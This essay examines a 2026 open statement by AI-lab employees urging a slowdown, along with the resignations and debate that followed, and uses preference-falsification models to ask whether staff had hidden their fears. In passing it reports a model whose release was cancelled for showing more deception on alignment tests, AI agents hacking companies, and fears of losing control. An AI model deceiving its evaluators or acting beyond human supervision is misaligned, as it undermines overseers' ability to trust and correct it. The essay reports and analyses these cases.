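By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That evening, Andrew Trask compared each company's signatures with its number of employees on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reprinted the results. Willison later gave a total of 1,324, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*.

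| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Trask searched the page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in the comments, and he seems to have compared signers from all of Google with the staff of DeepMind alone. The signers also included people who weren't researchers, such as a recruiter, a data engineer and people in sales. But none of this could explain why the share at Anthropic was about three times as high as at OpenAI. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, so it may attract people who were already worried about AI.

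Signers could leave out their names, in which case the list showed only their employer. On the first day, 267 of them, or 24%, withheld their names. Those who added comments wrote in a personal capacity.

Anthropic endorsed the statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI agreed that the world may need to slow AI development at some point, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), although its chief AI scientist had signed.

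Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who signed were therefore agreeing with their employers, which doesn't take much courage. Some may even have signed because their bosses did. The anonymous signers presumably saw some risk in giving their names, though not necessarily trouble at work. They may have feared online abuse or worried about what a future employer would think.

The careful wording also limits what a signature reveals, because a text that suits both Hadfield and Gao can't show much about what either of them wants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, complained that the statement was too soft about the danger of extinction. Mowshowitz partly agreed, but thought that many people wouldn't have signed if it had used stronger words such as "stop".

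### How it compares with earlier letters

Academics and other outsiders led the campaign behind the March 2023 open letter, which called for an immediate pause. By 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were asking for a way to slow down. That is a much smaller request, but they know far more than outsiders do about what their companies are about to build.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter now known as "A Right to Warn". They asked for freedom to criticize, not a change of pace. They argued that companies didn't have to disclose all they knew about the risks of their technology, as TIME reported, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking out. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risk and to support open debate, according to The Hill. They also asked for protection from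 retaliation, as Engadget reported in *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

Six of the 13 people who signed in 2024 stayed anonymous, or 46%, compared with 24% of signers in July 2026. Employees may have become less afraid to speak, but with only 13 people in the first group, the difference could be due to chance. The two groups also took different risks, because the 2024 signers were criticizing their employers, while most of the 2026 signers were asking for something their employers said they wanted too.

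### Resignations and replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had signed the July statement, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood but kept racing because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly.

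He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, as International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

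Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears them "express fear privately". Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly supported much of what he said, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

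Hubinger is probably quite a bit more worried than the typical respondent to the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, even though Hubinger's figure is similar to the survey's median of 10%. Hubinger was talking only about extinction within the next ten years, whereas the general AI Impacts question is broader and has no time limit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compared Hubinger's figure with a similar one from the 2022 survey.

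Some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. This is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Delangue has a point, because training models doesn't make people good at predicting how AI will affect the world, but Coxon can report what his colleagues told him without that skill.

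Coxon told the BBC that some of them were so afraid of instability that they were considering buying land. He said they had such fears in mind every day while working on the technology, but also wanted it to cure diseases and improve people's lives. Such people are clearly under strain, but his description doesn't show whether they still find the research itself absorbing.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon posted. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) says many of Benton's former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building. Benton was less worried about today's pace than about the much faster one companies are aiming for, and thought just holding progress at its present speed could be a win.

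On October 3, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there, led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases, and helped draft the rules for deciding whether a model is too risky to release. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards makes regular failures inevitable, and that these failures get worse as models improve. He wanted AI companies to plan more slowly and have more layers of protection, as nuclear power plants do, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

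OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. On September 28 it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception. The cancellation supports the claim that OpenAI sometimes holds models back, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection that the company relies on finding problems late.

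Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals may have made their colleagues more cautious about speaking out, whether or not the three had broken the rules.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He said he wasn't judging those who stay, and asked them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of a dangerous race. He has an interest in their answer because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he told readers that it lacks "time, and people like you".

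### The mood at The Curve

The Curve took place in early October, about a month after Coxon resigned. Besides laboratory staff and safety activists, it attracts funders, politicians and journalists. Pariser guessed that the median age of the researchers was around 30. Many sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so guests could speak more freely than usual. Pariser's account of the dread beneath the friendly surface is therefore a useful glimpse of semi-private opinion, even if the guests aren't typical.

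A friend of Pariser's at a major laboratory heard a rival company's plan for aligning its models and was disappointed to find it basically the same as their own laboratory's. The friend said that both plans covered about the next 14 months and that nobody had a reasonable plan for afterwards. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to think that AI would start taking over AI research in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. One laboratory leader had become much more worried about losing control after the Hugging Face incident.

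A panellist argued that researchers who want faster AI progress with less oversight should "feel bad" about saying so. If that attitude spreads, preference falsification could reverse direction. Researchers who want faster progress might keep quiet, which would make the field seem more united in favour of slowing down than it is.

### Why people stay

Many people who fear AI continue to build it. Benton says safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. The argument for staying has some force, since a resignation hardly slows a company down but removes someone who might have noticed a problem.

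Companies reason the same way about themselves. Marks said companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors. But every company can make this argument, and at most one can be the most responsible. A careful company that joins the race also puts more competitive pressure on the others. Bengio's objection goes further, since he thinks no company is prepared to build such systems safely. If he is right, being more careful than competitors isn't enough.

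Others stay because they have more influence inside. Bengio accepts that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. The cancelled Astra release suggests that tests by employees can change what a company does, and officials paid attention to the July statement largely because insiders had signed it. But Robinson had about as much influence over safety reporting as an employee could hope for, and he still concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. Safety staff may also make a dangerous company look more trustworthy than it is.

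The hope of great benefits can outweigh a considerable risk. If AI will cure major diseases, people will die during any delay who could have lived. Suppose a one-year delay costs 10 million lives that better medicine would have saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it costs, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

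Someone who puts that chance at 10% would only have to believe that a year's delay cuts it by an eightieth. So the size of the benefits is unlikely to decide the matter for people as worried as Hubinger. It matters more whether companies and governments would use the extra year to make AI safer, and someone who doubts that could reasonably oppose the delay.

Competition with China is the most common reason for refusing to slow down alone. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed the July statement but wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily but that an arms race with China would create terrible risks. Both are arguments for including China in an agreement. Michael Thiessen of Google thinks China could be included because it has shown interest in working together on safety.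 Coxon also wants China to take part, but he said that "excessive paranoia" about it sometimes helps Anthropic justify pushing ahead. Bengio thinks neither country is ready to build such AI safely, so it wouldn't help if the right one won. But he also recalls that a 1946 United States proposal for international control of nuclear weapons collapsed within a year.

Anthropic's stock market listing made many employees millionaires and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. An engineer with a family might reasonably ask why they should give up a fortune if leaving wouldn't slow anything down. The usual reply is that a fortune makes it harder to judge honestly whether the work is dangerous. But people who have already sold their shares can afford to leave, so the listing could eventually lead to more resignations.

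Enjoying the work can affect researchers' judgement too. Bengio writes that for a long time he played down warnings about AI, and believed what he needed to believe "so that I could keep doing the work I loved". Few others have directly linked enjoyment of AI research to views on its risks. If his experience is common, researchers who love their work may underestimate its dangers and find them easier to accept once they stop enjoying it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

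Finally, some people stay because they think the race will happen whatever they do. Coxon told TIME that many of his colleagues had accepted this and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Their resignation is understandable, and about half of the researchers in the London survey thought AGI was inevitable. Even if it is, people may still be able to influence when it arrives and how safe it is. Mowshowitz quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless but now believes six extra months could be decisive, because AI agents have made alignment researchers so much faster. People who are sure that nobody can slow the race also won't try, which can make their belief come true.

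### Were people hiding their doubts?

The accounts of private fear suggest that laboratory staff may have been falsifying their preferences, or hiding in public what they thought in private, and stopped in 2026. Timur Kuran explained how such a change can happen suddenly. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is how much public support they need to see before they speak up. He used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

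Imagine ten researchers who all privately want AI to slow down. The number of colleagues each needs to hear from first is

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first researcher speaks up without any support. Everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nothing more happens, and an outsider would think that only one in ten wants a slowdown. Now suppose that one of the two researchers with a threshold of 2 becomes a little braver, perhaps because a chief executive has said something similar, and needs only one person to go first. This researcher speaks up, which makes two, so the other researcher with a threshold of 2 speaks up as well. That makes three, and so on until all ten have publicly supported a slowdown, although none of them has changed their mind about it.

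A small difference can also stop the process. If the researcher with a threshold of 5 needed to hear from eight colleagues instead, only five people would speak. This could be why earlier warnings had less effect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, Jan Leike criticized OpenAI when he left in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Leike's post got 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

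But the same public change could happen if nobody had been hiding their views. Perhaps only one of the ten wanted a slowdown at first, and the other nine changed their minds when AI agents started hacking companies. Many comments on the July statement fit this explanation. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. Stephanie Chan of Google kept being surprised by the pace, however often she updated her predictions. Alex Cloud of Anthropic used to write his own code and now only gives instructions to Claude. He expects this trend to continue and thinks AI development may eventually need almost no human input.

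Other signers seem to have been thinking about thresholds. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in different companies and countries see that the others also think they need to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish this common knowledge. But only 70 people, about 6% of signers, had commented by the end of the first day. It's also easier to write "I was surprised" than "I was afraid to say this before", so the comments may make changes of mind look more common than they were.

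At least 85% of the signatures in the later totals were already there on the first day. If the published list had made many hesitant people feel safe enough to sign, most signatures should have come after publication, so publication doesn't seem to have started a big cascade. One could still have happened earlier, while employees were passing the statement around privately, or later, in the form of posts and resignations.

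Anonymous surveys show that many AI researchers had serious doubts well before the events of 2026. In December 2024, half of the AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Private views may also have changed since then, because support for a slowdown was much higher in the Cybernews poll of October 2026. If researchers had only become more open, their confidential answers should have stayed about the same. But the two polls aren't directly comparable, and neither focused on frontier laboratories.

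Lichtenberg also attributes the public's reaction to opposition to data centres. Many Americans opposed their construction by September 2026, so they were ready to believe bad news about AI. He also mentions Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Private opinions change in such a cascade, though for a poor reason, whereas in Kuran's threshold model they stay the same and people only become willing to reveal them. A large audience therefore isn't evidence that Coxon was right, or that laboratory staff agreed with him.

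Separating these explanations would have required a survey of laboratory employees before and after the summer of 2026, with some answering anonymously and others under their own names. The table gives invented examples of the results each explanation might produce, measured as the share who want slower progress.

| Explanation | Anonymous, before | Anonymous, after | Named, before | Named, after |
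|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped hiding their views | 50% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| People changed their minds | 10% | 45% | 10% | 45% |

It is too late to collect answers from before this incident, but a team that started today would have them for the next one. The organizers of the July statement could help by publishing each signer's department and date of signing, as long as this didn't identify anyone. A cascade would tend to spread from team to team as colleagues spoke up, while news of an incident would affect many unconnected teams at about the same time. A falling share of anonymous signatures would suggest that people felt safer.

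Both explanations are probably partly true. The signers' comments and the order of events suggest that many employees did become more worried in 2026. Coxon, Benton and Marks describe fears that go well beyond the careful wording of the July statement, so people seem to have been hiding the strength of their worry more than the worry itself. The two processes can also reinforce each other, because an incident that frightens some people can make it easier for others to say what they already thought.

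### What the companies did

The companies' actions were mixed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and locked away the research model involved. On August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time, according to Nolan. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started work on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. Benton points out that companies could currently face antitrust lawsuits if they agree to hold back together. The US government could remove that obstacle, but on September 14 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes".

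On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei then announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had led to the decision. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable.

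In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This isn't so surprising, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals haven't agreed to wait. The postponement would probably be much longer if OpenAI and Google also delayed their training for six weeks. The estimate doesn't measure how much safer the delay might make Anthropic's next model.
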